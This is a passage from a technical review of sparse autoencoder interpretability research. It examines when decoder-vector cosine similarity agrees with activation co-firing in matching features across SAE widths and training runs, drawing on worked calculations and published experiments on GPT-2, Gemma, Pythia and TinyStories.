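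Real child features cannot have exactly the same surroundings, because a linear encoder needs some difference in the activations to tell their inputs apart. Some of that difference is likely to enter the decoder vectors. Suppose each child's vector is the parent's direction plus an extra part of its own, and that the extra parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the parent. If the decoder cosine between parent and child is 0.9, the cosine between siblings is then $0.9^2$, or 0.81. A child's siblings therefore rank below its parent by cosine, but a cut-off of 0.8 would still accept sibling pairs that never fire together.

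### Absorption

In absorption, a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one fires. For example, a language model might represent "country" and "Canada" as perpendicular directions, both present on the word "Canada". One SAE has a separate feature for each direction, and both features fire on that word. A second SAE has a country feature that fires on every country except Canada, and a Canada feature whose decoder vector includes the country direction. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well.

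Suvorikova and colleagues calculate the similarities assuming that the two true features keep a fixed ratio of strengths wherever both are present. The table shows the case where they are equally strong on "Canada" and this word accounts for a quarter of the country feature's energy in the first SAE.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Activation cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Country and Canada, both in the first SAE | 0 | 0.50 |
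| Country and Canada, both in the second SAE | 0.71 | 0 |
| Country in the first, country in the second | 1 | 0.87 |
| Canada in the first, Canada in the second | 0.71 | 1 |
| Country in the first, Canada in the second | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Canada in the first, country in the second | 0 | 0 |

Three cases have the same decoder cosine, 0.71, but activation cosines of 0, 0.5 and 1. Within a single SAE, absorption turns a missed pair into a false match, even though the text and the language model are the same.

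An L1 penalty favours the second SAE, because it uses one feature instead of two on the word "Canada". When the two true features are equally strong, the penalty on those tokens falls by 29%, as it did in the merger of $e_1$ and $e_2$. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the saving is positive at any ratio of strengths and for any penalty above zero, but it is only about 9% if the country direction is a tenth as strong as the Canada direction. The proof compares only these two arrangements, so it doesn't show that training will end in either.

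### Similar effects on the model's output

Researchers often want to know whether two features have similar effects on the model's output, and both measures are relevant to this question. Let $F$ be the part of the model that maps the activation to an output, such as the next-token scores. Removing feature $j$ changes the activation by $-h_j d_j$. If this change is small, the output changes by about $-h_j J d_j$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of the activation.

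Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the cosine between two features' output changes, taken over all inputs together. If $J$ is the same for every input, it comes out of the averages and the first-order version of this similarity splits into two factors:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot\frac{(Jd_j)\cdot(Jd_k)}{\|Jd_j\|\,\|Jd_k\|}$$

Causal similarity is the product of the activation cosine and the cosine between the decoder vectors after $J$ has transformed them. For example, a pair with an activation cosine of 0.5 and a transformed cosine of 0.8 has a causal similarity of 0.4.

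The transformed cosine is never above 1 in size, so activation cosine sets an upper limit on causal similarity. Decoder cosine sets no limit, because $J$ can change the angle between two vectors. It can map perpendicular decoder vectors to the same output change, or nearly parallel ones to opposite changes. For example, if two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.98 and the part they share has no effect on the output, only their differences affect it. Those differences point in opposite directions, so the pair's causal similarity is the negative of its activation cosine. This is an extreme case, and the proof doesn't show how often anything like it happens in a language model.

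So two features with a low activation cosine can't have high causal similarity, but two with a high activation cosine can have causal similarity of either sign. Features with similar effects can also have a causal similarity near zero, as the base64 features for letters and digits would. The transformed cosine by itself measures whether features have the same effect when each is active, and decoder cosine equals it only if $J$ preserves angles.

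The constant-Jacobian assumption holds exactly when everything after the SAE's layer is linear apart from a constant offset, which is not true of a language model. If $J$ varies, the upper limit becomes an activation cosine that gives more weight to inputs where the output is more sensitive. Suppose two features each fire on 100 tokens, always with the same strength, and share 20 of them. Their activation cosine is 0.20. If the output is three times as sensitive to both features on the shared tokens as elsewhere, the limit rises to 0.69, and the causal similarity can reach it.

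The first-order approximation can also fail when removing a feature is a large change. In one example from Suvorikova and colleagues, the output is $F(z) = z + Kz^3$. At $z = 0$ its slope is 1 and its curvature is 0 for every value of $K$, yet lowering $z$ by 1 changes the output by $-1-K$ instead of the predicted $-1$. Measuring causal effects directly avoids both problems but takes far more computation.

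### How the wrong L0 mixes features

So far the true features have been fixed directions that the SAE either finds or combines in a known way. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that the choice of L0 can also make the decoder vectors reflect which features co-occur in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five perpendicular true features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. One, which we can call the hub, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other.

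An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions, but one with an L0 of 1.8 did not, even though its training started from the correct answer. Each of the four decoder vectors gained a positive component of the hub, but no component of the other three. When the correlation with the hub was −0.4, the hub component was negative. The component grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero.

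The SAE mixes features because this reduces its reconstruction error. In a larger experiment with 50 true features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same limit. When a true feature is present but the limit leaves no room for it, an active feature that includes some of its direction can partly reconstruct it. The L0 of 5 affected every feature. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also led to mixing but left many features correct.

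The accompanying proof illustrates this with two true features. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear together on another 40%, and the second almost never appears alone. The SAE has two features but can use only one at a time. With the correct directions, its average error is 0.4. If its first feature instead combines the two true directions in a ratio of 60 to 40, the error falls to 0.154. The decoder cosine between the two SAE features is then 0.55, but their activation cosine is 0 because they never fire together. The true features produce a false match in this SAE even though they often occur together.

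With a less severe limit, decoder cosine can reflect real co-occurrence, but it also makes some uncorrelated features look similar. If the hub's own vector stays correct and each of the other four vectors has a cosine of 0.3 with it, any two of those four have a cosine of 0.09 with each other, even though their features are uncorrelated. The correlated pairs still rank higher. If the correlation with the hub is negative, the cosines are −0.3 with the hub and 0.09 between the other features, so two features look slightly similar only because each tends to be inactive when the hub is active.

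The proof covers SAEs without biases. It derives a pressure to mix two features that is proportional to the average product of their strengths, which are positive. That average is positive even when the features are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so the proof predicts positive mixing in cases where the experiments found no mixing or negative mixing. This difference may arise because a bias can absorb a feature's average contribution, leaving the SAE only the feature's correlation with others to exploit.

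Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the same pattern in SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The average absolute decoder cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the features were most useful for classifying text at about the same L0. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so the rise is consistent with mixing but doesn't prove it. If mixing is the cause, it is probably widespread, since many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. In the artificial data, SAEs that began training with too low an L0 kept many wrong features even after L0 rose to the correct value.

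### How correlated data arrange a model's own features

These experiments assumed that the true features were perpendicular. If a language model gives similar directions to properties that occur together, an SAE that recovers those directions correctly will show a link between decoder cosine and co-occurrence even without mixing.

Early toy models gave mixed results. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that correlated features sometimes merge into one, while features that are rarely active together tend to share a subspace. Features in a shared subspace can point in opposite directions, and a ReLU then removes the negative value that each produces in the other's output.

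Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlations from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a small network to compress each record into $m$ numbers and reconstruct it, with one direction per word. The words are the true features, so their correlations are known.

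In this network, each word present adds to the reconstruction of every other word in proportion to the dot product of their directions. If the words are unrelated, the contribution is noise. But "December" often appears with "Christmas", so giving them similar directions helps the network reconstruct both. In 81% of the test records that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from its context than from the word alone.

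Whether a network uses this arrangement depends on how tightly it has to compress the data. With $m = 200$, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at $m = 800$ but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favors clusters because keeping 10,000 words apart and filtering out the noise requires a sum of squared weights of about 10,000, while using the correlations requires only about $m$.

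A smaller experiment shows that the same data can produce very different geometries. It used 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. When the network compressed the features into fewer than six numbers, their directions also formed a ring, with correlated neighbours close together. With six to ten numbers, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, they were all perpendicular, so their directions no longer reflected the correlations. Features can also change at different network sizes. In the network trained on Wikipedia, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where Roman numerals still had an ordered structure.

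A language model has far more properties to represent than dimensions, and developers usually train with weight decay, so some of this structure probably carries over. However, Prieto and colleagues counted words as co-occurring when they appeared in the same block of text. "January" and "February" often appear in the same passage but never as the same token, so SAE features for the two words could have similar decoder vectors and an activation cosine near zero. If Prieto and colleagues' result extends to language models, decoder cosine should track co-firing within blocks, as Li and colleagues measured it, better than co-firing on single tokens.

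Similar directions can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once, so that no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear readout fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Nearby cities get similar directions here because the task requires their coordinates. To distinguish this geometry from the kind that correlations produce, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether it matches the features' co-activation, so using decoder cosine does not remove the need to measure co-activation.

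## Features from SAEs of different widths

How closely decoder cosine and co-activation agree in trained SAEs is an empirical question, and there is little evidence for SAEs of different widths. The main evidence comes from one pair of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. In their 2024 post, Bussmann and Leask report a high correlation between the two measures for similar features but give no number. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Leask and colleagues report an R² of 0.87 between decoder cosine and activation similarity for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5.

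### The comparison on GPT-2 Small

The two SAEs have 768 and 1,536 features and reconstruct the vector entering layer 8. Both were trained on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty. For each feature in the wider SAE, Bussmann and Leask computed the decoder cosine with all 768 features in the narrower one and kept the highest value. Many of these values cluster close to 1, which indicates a near-copy in the narrower SAE. The rest range down to much lower values.

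In the post's example of a close match, a feature in the wider SAE has a decoder cosine of 0.99 with a feature in the narrower SAE. Both fire strongly on the word "with", make similar next tokens more likely, and share some of their top-activating passages. In its example of a poor match, a feature in the wider SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest match in the narrower SAE, with a cosine of 0.35, is a feature for "suggest", "note" and "report". The next two, both at 0.30, are a feature for "surely" and "no doubt" and a feature for "protect" and "security". None of the three is a feature for "make sure", even though their cosines are well above the 0.11 that the best of 768 random directions would reach.

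The narrower SAE does reconstruct that phrase less accurately. Its mean squared error is 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" feature fires and 2.70 elsewhere, a difference of 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the wider SAE. Bussmann and Leask found a similar pattern on average across all 657 features whose best match is 0.7 or lower.

Leask and colleagues prefer decoder cosine to activation similarity because it takes less computation and captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction. Neither reason concerns when features fire, so the claim that decoder cosine also tracks firing depends on the figure of 0.87.

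### What the 0.87 supports

If the coefficient is the square of an ordinary correlation, the correlation is 0.93. Decoder cosine therefore predicts activation similarity well within this set of pairs, and few of the pairs can have nearly parallel decoder vectors but unrelated firing. This is evidence that false matches are uncommon, at least between these two SAEs.

The coefficient measures how closely the points follow a fitted line, not whether the two values are equal. If activation similarity were always $2c-1$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine, the fit would be perfect, but a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.75 would have an activation similarity of 0.5. The paper's text gives no slope or intercept, so a reader can't convert one measure into the other.

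A high coefficient can also come mostly from the difference between two groups of pairs. Suppose half the pairs had a decoder cosine of 0.95 and an activation similarity of about 0.9, while the other half had 0.6 and about 0.4. If activation similarity had a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half, the coefficient would be 0.86, even though decoder cosine could not predict differences within either half. The cluster of near-copies close to 1 makes this a realistic worry. Near-copies are easy to recognise by any measure, and the harder cases lie between about 0.5 and 0.9.

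The result also depends on which activation measure the comparison used, and the post and the paper describe it differently. When a feature splits evenly into two, the parent and each child have a plain activation cosine of 0.71 but a masked cosine of 1. A feature and its narrower child would therefore count as agreement under the masked version, but under the plain version their activation cosine would be well below that of near-copies with the same decoder cosine.

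The larger problem is that the comparison includes only pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Like any shortlist chosen by decoder cosine, it can reveal false matches but not missed pairs. The two SAEs form about 1.18 million pairs, and more than 99% of them would fall outside the comparison even if every feature in the wider SAE had five partners above 0.5. If one in a thousand of the excluded pairs fired together strongly, the comparison would miss nearly 1,200 pairs, and the coefficient would still be 0.87.

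To support their method, Leask and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues' observation that features with similar behaviour in SAEs of different sizes have decoder vectors that cluster together. The 0.87 comes from testing the converse, whether features with high decoder cosine behave similarly, so it doesn't confirm that observation.

### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues also test decoder cosine without using activation similarity. In SAE stitching, they move features from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measure the change in reconstruction error. A transferred feature keeps its own encoder weights and decoder vector, and its contribution $h_j(x)\,d_j$ is added to the reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature supplied information the narrower SAE lacked. If it rises, the SAE is probably now representing the same information twice.

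They call a feature in the wider SAE novel if its highest decoder cosine with the narrower SAE is below a threshold, and a reconstruction feature if it is above. The threshold for the GPT-2 SAEs is 0.7. Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 features to the 768-feature SAE, one at a time, with these results:

| Highest decoder cosine | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower | 628 | 29 | 657 |
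| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The decoder cosine threshold correctly predicts whether a feature increases or reduces the error for 1,226 features, or 80%, compared with 59% for predicting that every feature reduces it. The threshold is more reliable for features with a low cosine, 96% of which reduced the error as predicted. Almost a third of the features with a high cosine also reduced the error, and these account for 281 of the 310 wrong predictions.

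These percentages probably make the threshold look slightly better than it is, because Bussmann and Leask chose it after seeing where most features changed from reducing the error to increasing it. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary and add that 0.7 is close to the point at which two vectors are more aligned than perpendicular (a cosine of 0.71, or 45 degrees).

Adding all 657 low-cosine features lowered the narrower SAE's error by almost 10%, closing roughly half the gap to the wider SAE. The researchers swapped in the remaining features instead of adding them. They linked every pair of features with a decoder cosine above 0.7, then replaced the narrower SAE's features in each connected group with the wider SAE's. Most swaps raised the error when made individually, but almost all reduced the number of active features. Adding the low-cosine features first and then swapping the groups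 let them move smoothly from the narrower SAE to the wider one.

### How stitching relates to co-activation

A short calculation shows what the sign of the change depends on. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of an activation that the narrower SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding feature $j$, with a decoder vector of length 1, changes the average squared error by

$$\Delta = E[h_j^2] - 2\,E[h_j\,(e \cdot d_j)]$$

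This leaves out the small adjustment that stitching makes to the decoder's offset, which is nearly identical across these SAEs. Now suppose that the activation really contains $h_j d_j$ and that only one feature in the narrower SAE, feature $k$, overlaps with it. If their decoder cosine is $c$, the unreconstructed part along $d_j$ is $h_j - c\,h_k$, so

$$\Delta = 2c\,E[h_j h_k] - E[h_j^2]$$

If the two features have equal energy, the error falls when the product of their decoder cosine and activation cosine is less than one half. If the two cosines are equal, the error falls when both are below 0.71. This may be why the sign tends to change near 0.7, although the model is too simple for the agreement to be strong evidence.

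Stitching therefore tests a mixture of the two measures, so the 281 features that had a high cosine but still reduced the error may not all be false matches. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.9 and an activation cosine of 0.5 could be a false match, and its product is 0.45, so the error falls. But a borderline pair with cosines of 0.72 and 0.68 gives almost the same result, and few people would call that a false match.

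Even an exact duplicate can reduce the error if the original feature fires too weakly, which the L1 penalty is known to cause. If the narrower SAE reconstructs less than two-thirds of a feature's true strength, adding a second copy brings the total closer to it. Measuring the activation cosines of the 281 features would distinguish between these explanations, but neither the post nor the paper does so.

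The 657 low-cosine features are no better as evidence about missed pairs. If $c$ is 0, the formula reduces to $-E[h_j^2]$, and the error falls by the same amount whether the two features always fire together or never do. A feature that fired on the same tokens as one in the narrower SAE, but added a perpendicular direction, would count as a success for the threshold. That is correct if the goal is to improve the reconstruction, but it would be a miss if the goal is to find features that respond to the same text.

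The 29 low-cosine features that increased the error may include combinations of features the narrower SAE already has. If a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of equal strength, a feature for blue squares has a decoder cosine of 0.71 with each. A feature for large blue squares has a cosine of 0.58 with each of its three parts. The threshold would classify this feature as novel, although the narrower SAE can already reconstruct everything it contributes.

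### When a cosine near 0.7 hides identical firing

Another experiment by Bussmann and Leask contains pairs of features whose firing is known to match. They built "Frankenstein SAEs" by starting with the 768-feature SAE and adding, from each progressively wider SAE, the features whose decoder cosine with every feature already collected was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder. One Frankenstein SAE with 40,214 features had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because many more features are active on each token in a Frankenstein SAE.

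The retraining left the encoder directions unchanged, so each feature fired on the same inputs as before. Yet two features' new decoder vectors had cosines of only 0.73 and 0.74 with their originals, which means they had turned by more than 40 degrees. The activation cosine between the old and new versions should be 1 for both features, and the first still promoted largely the same next tokens. Retraining a decoder on its own is artificial, but separate training runs can produce something similar. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a feature whose top-activating contexts showed the same pattern in three runs, although its decoder cosines with its two counterparts were 0.65 and 0.79. With a threshold of 0.7, only the second would count as a match.

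Frankenstein SAEs also show that small overlaps between features accumulate, so a feature that looks new compared with each other feature individually may not be new compared with all of them together. Without retraining, the SAEs' performance began to degrade once they contained features from too many widths. Bussmann and Leask attribute this to directions that the features still share at cosines of up to 0.7.

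### Larger differences in width

Doubling the width is a mild test. The narrower SAE has exactly as many features as the activation has entries, so its decoder vectors could in principle all be perpendicular. Its features also fire unusually often, on one token in 22 on average, which is about a hundred times as often as those in the 98,304-feature SAE for the same layer.

The connection between decoder vectors and firing is likely to be weaker when features have close neighbours. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that features with a close neighbour in the same SAE tend to have a lower cosine between their own encoder and decoder weights. Its explanation is the same as Nanda's, that encoders also have to suppress interference. Features in wider SAEs generally have more close neighbours, so a relationship found at widths of 768 and 1,536 may not hold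 at 100,000.

Splitting also goes further as the gap in width grows. In a comment under the 2024 post, one of its authors reported that a weekday feature in the 768-feature SAE splits into features for individual days in the SAE with 49,152. The weekday feature's vector seemed close to the average of the day vectors. If every pair of the seven day vectors had a cosine of 0.5, each vector would have a cosine of 0.76 with their average and pass the threshold. But if each day accounted for a seventh of the weekday feature's energy, the splitting model of Suvorikova and colleagues would give each day feature an activation cosine of only 0.38 with the weekday feature. Each day feature would therefore match the weekday feature by decoder cosine or by overlap, but not by activation cosine.

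Composition could produce the opposite disagreement. Leask and colleagues studied composition by training a meta-SAE, which rebuilds the decoder vectors of another SAE from a smaller set of parts. Their meta-SAE for the 49,152-feature SAE had 2,304 parts. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It used an average of four parts per feature and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The parts closely resembled features in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

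If four perpendicular parts contributed equally to that 55%, a typical feature in the wide SAE would have a decoder cosine of about 0.37 with each. A narrow SAE's features for scientists and famous people may well fire on every mention of Einstein, which would give each an overlap coefficient of 1 with the Einstein feature. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would miss both relationships. This calculation is rough, and no one appears to have measured how often the narrow features fire. It suggests that missed pairs become more common at larger differences in width, the part of the range that the 0.87 doesn't cover.

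### Other models and architectures

Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The threshold that best separated helpful from harmful additions fell to 0.4, and they could again use it to move smoothly from one SAE to the other.

The paper doesn't explain the lower value. The cause may be that several features in the narrower SAE each overlap a little with the added one. Their contributions add up in the calculation above, so two features with modest cosines can contribute as much as one with a high cosine. A feature with a cosine of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction feature in Gemma. The paper reports no activation similarities for the Gemma SAEs, and even for GPT-2, the 0.87 figure doesn't cover cosines between 0.4 and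 0.5.

Bussmann and Leask mention similar results for two SAEs on Pythia-410M, with 8,192 and 16,384 features, again without checking activations. They call their choice of decoder cosine somewhat arbitrary and say another measure might separate novel features from reconstruction features more cleanly. They had not tried SAEs for attention or MLP layers, or much larger language models. The later paper notes that it tested only two language models and moderate SAE widths, not very large SAEs.

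*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope features with those of SAEs trained on text from one domain, once by decoder weights and once by encoder weights. Most features with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine, but a smaller group matched different features in the two cases. This gives some indirect support for using decoder cosine to estimate co-activation, since encoder weights more directly determine when a feature fires, but thresholds, offsets and the text itself also affect co-activation.

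In at least one architecture, decoder cosine would find very few matches between SAEs because of how the decoders are built. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each decoder vector to a few non-zero entries, in positions drawn at random before training. The most compressed version for the language model Qwen2.5-3B keeps 7 entries out of about 2,000. Two features with independently drawn positions have none in common about 98% of the time, and their decoder cosine is then exactly 0, however similarly they fire.

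No published study appears to have repeated the 0.87 measurement on wider SAEs, on other architectures or over the full range of decoder cosines. Suvorikova and colleagues measure activation cosines in four language models, but only between SAEs of the same width. Testing the full range of decoder cosines would be easy for the original pair of SAEs, since the full table has only 1.18 million activation cosines.

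## Features from separate training runs

Two SAEs with the same width, trained on the same activations in the same order, can still learn different features if their weights start from different random values. A feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of training. Most studies of recurrence compare only weights. The few that also compare when features fire suggest that decoder cosine and co-activation can give very different estimates of how much two runs have in common.

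### Pairing the features of two runs

The features of an SAE have no meaningful order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing runs. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in the first run with the most similar feature in the second. Several features in the first run can have the same match, and some features in the second may have none. One-to-one matching uses every feature once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

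Suppose one run has features A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and their decoder cosines are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65) rather than A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10). A1 is not paired with B1, its closest match, because A2 has no other good match. One-to-one matching works well for testing whether two runs learned the same set of features, but it handles splitting badly because, if B1 splits into A1 and A2, only one of them can be matched to it.

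Either method works with either measure of similarity. The Hungarian algorithm can take longer than the comparison, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI reports in a blog post that matching two SAEs with 131,000 features each took 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory. Measuring co-activation on a small model probably takes far less time, so the matching could cancel the time saved by choosing decoder cosine.

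Suvorikova and colleagues use a third method, optimal transport, which can match one feature to several. It gives each feature a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total energy, then moves that weight to the other SAE's features in the way that minimizes total dissimilarity, weighted by the amount moved. In one example, two features from different runs both fire on "mom" and "dad". About 99% of the first feature's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the second feature's weight. The second feature is broader or stronger, and the rest of its weight comes from other features, which a one-to-one matching can't show.

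### Encoder and decoder matchings

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They matched features between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%.

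The share of an SAE's features that have a counterpart in another run grows slowly as more runs are compared. Paulo and Belrose compared one SAE with eight others and still found no counterpart for about 35% of its features. Two runs shared fewer features when the SAEs were wider or had more active features per token, and more when training lasted longer. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better across runs than TopK SAEs. The matching method barely changed the shared fraction, since the Hungarian algorithm matched most features to their nearest neighbour.

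An EleutherAI post reports that, at a width of 131,000, matching by encoder weights gives a different partner than matching by decoder weights for more than 30% of features. At a width of 32,768, the average cosine is 0.72 where the two matchings agree and 0.33 where they don't. The post also reports that 53% of features are shared, while the paper reports 42% for what looks like the same experiment. Neither explains the difference, so these fractions may depend on details of training.

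Comparing encoder weights is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether matched features fire on the same inputs, because these weights largely determine when a feature fires. Encoder and decoder cosines are strongly correlated, and both are usually low when the matchings disagree. A feature whose decoder vector has a close counterpart in the other run will therefore usually have a similar encoder there, which is some evidence that false matches are uncommon. But some of this agreement is automatic, because training initialises the decoder as the transpose of the encoder and the two remain partly aligned afterwards. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature fires also depends on the activations of all the other features, which may differ between runs.

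Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder and decoder matchings can pair a feature with the same counterpart even when both cosines are only moderate. The pair may simply be the best available by both measures, so the threshold of 0.7 matters as well as the agreement.

### Recurrence and the meaning of features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic about recurrence. Their score for two SAEs of width $m$ uses decoder vectors only:

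$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|s_{\text{dec}}(j,\pi(j))\right|$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$. PW-MCC stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, but despite the name, the score does not use correlations between activations. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

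Song and colleagues' average cosine of 0.80 doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features that pass a threshold on both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used SAEs half as wide, at a different place in the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest score. Careful tuning can therefore achieve 0.80, but an SAE tuned for something else could well score lower.

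The absolute value in the formula makes it a questionable guide to whether two features fire on the same inputs. The formula counts opposite decoder vectors as a perfect match. But SAE activations are never negative, so one feature can only add the direction that the other subtracts, and the two would probably fire on different inputs.

To see whether the score reflects meaning, Song and colleagues generated a written explanation of each feature and had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10:

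| Decoder cosine of the matched pair | Number of pairs | Average similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Explanations of this kind usually describe the text on which a feature fires, so the table is indirect evidence that features with higher decoder cosine fire on more similar text. The table is too coarse to distinguish a cosine of 0.6 from one of 0.95, because each average comes from 20 sampled pairs and the bottom row contains 83% of all pairs. Two features can also have similar explanations without firing together. For example, the base64 features for letters and for digits would both be described as responding to base64.

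The low ratings in the upper rows don't rule out missed pairs, because the test paired features by decoder cosine. It would never include a counterpart that fires on the same tokens but adds a different direction. The published examples with cosines below 0.7 are also limited evidence, because Paulo and Belrose deliberately picked pairs with a good explanation in one run and a poor one in the other. One pair, with a cosine of 0.10, consists of a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations and one for fragments of words.

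*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns are constrained to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, so a good explanation of a feature is not strong evidence that training found a real direction. If two such SAEs have decoders fixed at independent random values, their decoder cosines will be at chance level. Measuring their activation cosines would show how far firing patterns can recur across runs without matching decoder vectors.

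Features that fire more often tend to recur more across training runs. Song and colleagues found an average decoder cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the most frequent features had counterparts in every run and the rarest had none. But many features without a counterpart fired more often than some that recurred in every run, so frequency is not a reliable substitute for comparing features across runs.

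A feature that doesn't recur may still be correct. In one experiment on artificial data, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones. Each SAE recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, counting only the 80 features that matched them best. The score between runs was only 0.77, but it also covered the 80 spare features, which each run can use differently.

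### What a random dictionary would score

A recurrence score should be compared with the cosine expected by chance for the best match among thousands of vectors, rather than for a single pair. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random vectors has an average cosine of about 0.15. EleutherAI found an average of 0.33 where the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Those pairs count as unshared, even though their average is about twice the chance level.

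In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives this baseline from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and the formula comes within 0.03% of simulated values. In SAEs for a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73. Because the model has only 128 dimensions, the chance level was about 0.30, so the score was 2.4 times chance. SAEs for one layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

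Liu also describes a false signal of agreement between runs early in training. Resampling, which resets features that have stopped firing, drove the average cosine up to 0.89 at epoch 10, but the average then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) adds checks of activation similarity, firing overlap and causal effects. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but the activation and functional checks lagged behind. A rise in decoder cosine is therefore weak evidence that features in a partly trained SAE have begun to fire alike.

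How many features recur across runs depends on the amount of text as well as the length of training. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, keeping the number of training steps fixed. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so we can't infer from low reconstruction error that decoder vectors or firing patterns will recur.

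### The same SAEs scored both ways

Suvorikova and colleagues compare the two measures across runs most directly. They trained five TopK SAEs, differing only in random seed, on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for children's stories. Each SAE has 64 features, with 16 active on each token. The table gives averages over the ten pairs of runs, measured on stories about families and stories about animals.

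| Score | Family | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, one-to-one | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Decoder cosine, nearest neighbour | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Activation cosine, one-to-one | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Activation cosine, nearest neighbour | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| Features with an activation cosine of at least 0.7 | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Pearson correlation, one-to-one | 0.476 | 0.477 |

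With a threshold of 0.7, almost no features recur by decoder cosine, while nearly a third recur by activation cosine. Decoder cosine would miss most of the matches that activation cosine identifies.

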